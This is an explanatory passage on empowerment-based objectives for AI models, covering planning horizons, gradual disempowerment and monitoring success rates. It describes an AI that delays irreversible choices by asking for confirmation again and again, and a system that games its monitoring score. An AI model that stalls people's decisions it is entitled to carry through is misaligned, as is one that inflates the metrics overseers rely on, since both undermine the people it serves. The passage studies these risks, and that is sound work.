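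A long horizon has the opposite problem. Zhao points out that an assistant that looks too far ahead will keep telling people to save money and never to spend it. Someone who pays $100 for a good dinner has less money for everything else, whatever the horizon. No single horizon suits every decision, and the empowerment formula doesn't provide a way to choose one.

Measuring attainment helps with this, because power then includes the chance of reaching a goal. An AI that never let anyone commit would make every irreversible goal unreachable, so Heitzig and Potham's AI eventually obeys. But it still has a reason to delay, because a person making an irreversible choice between two goals has 1 bit of power before the choice and none afterwards. The less the AI discounts for delay, the more often it asks for confirmation. With a 10% error rate, reducing the discount from 1% per step to 0.01% raises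 the best number of confirmations from one to about three. A person who had already thought carefully about her decision might find that obstructive.

### Many small losses of control

Losses of control too small to notice in one conversation can add up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) for the concern that people could lose control to AI through many transfers that are each unremarkable.

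A reward for human empowerment might not prevent this, because it measures what people can do while the assistant is working. Suppose each task a person hands over raises her empowerment with the assistant by 0.1 bits, but lowers her empowerment without it by 0.2 bits because her skills fade. After 20 tasks, the reward has risen every time, and she has gained 2 bits with the assistant but lost 4 without it.

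Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might at some point start acting at random, or even trying to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to make sure people could manage without it. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested this.

Developers could also monitor systems already in use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to calculate a minimum for goal revelation from a system's records of how often people reach the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals an average interaction fulfils. Suppose there are ten possible goals and the average interaction fulfils one, so chance alone would fulfil the right one 10% of the time. If people succeed 80% of the time, the minimum is 1.97 bits. If success falls to 50%, the minimum drops to 0.74 bits, which could serve as a warning.

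Developers can misread the figure if they look at it alone, because it is also above zero when people succeed less often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using it only for monitoring, since a system trained to raise its own score could make the score meaningless.

With a chatbot, someone would also have to label what each user wanted and whether they got it. Users who sent Claude's drafts to a partner word for word would probably be labeled successes, even if some of them later regretted it. The success rate could rise simply because people had stopped trying to do anything the chatbot couldn't do for them.
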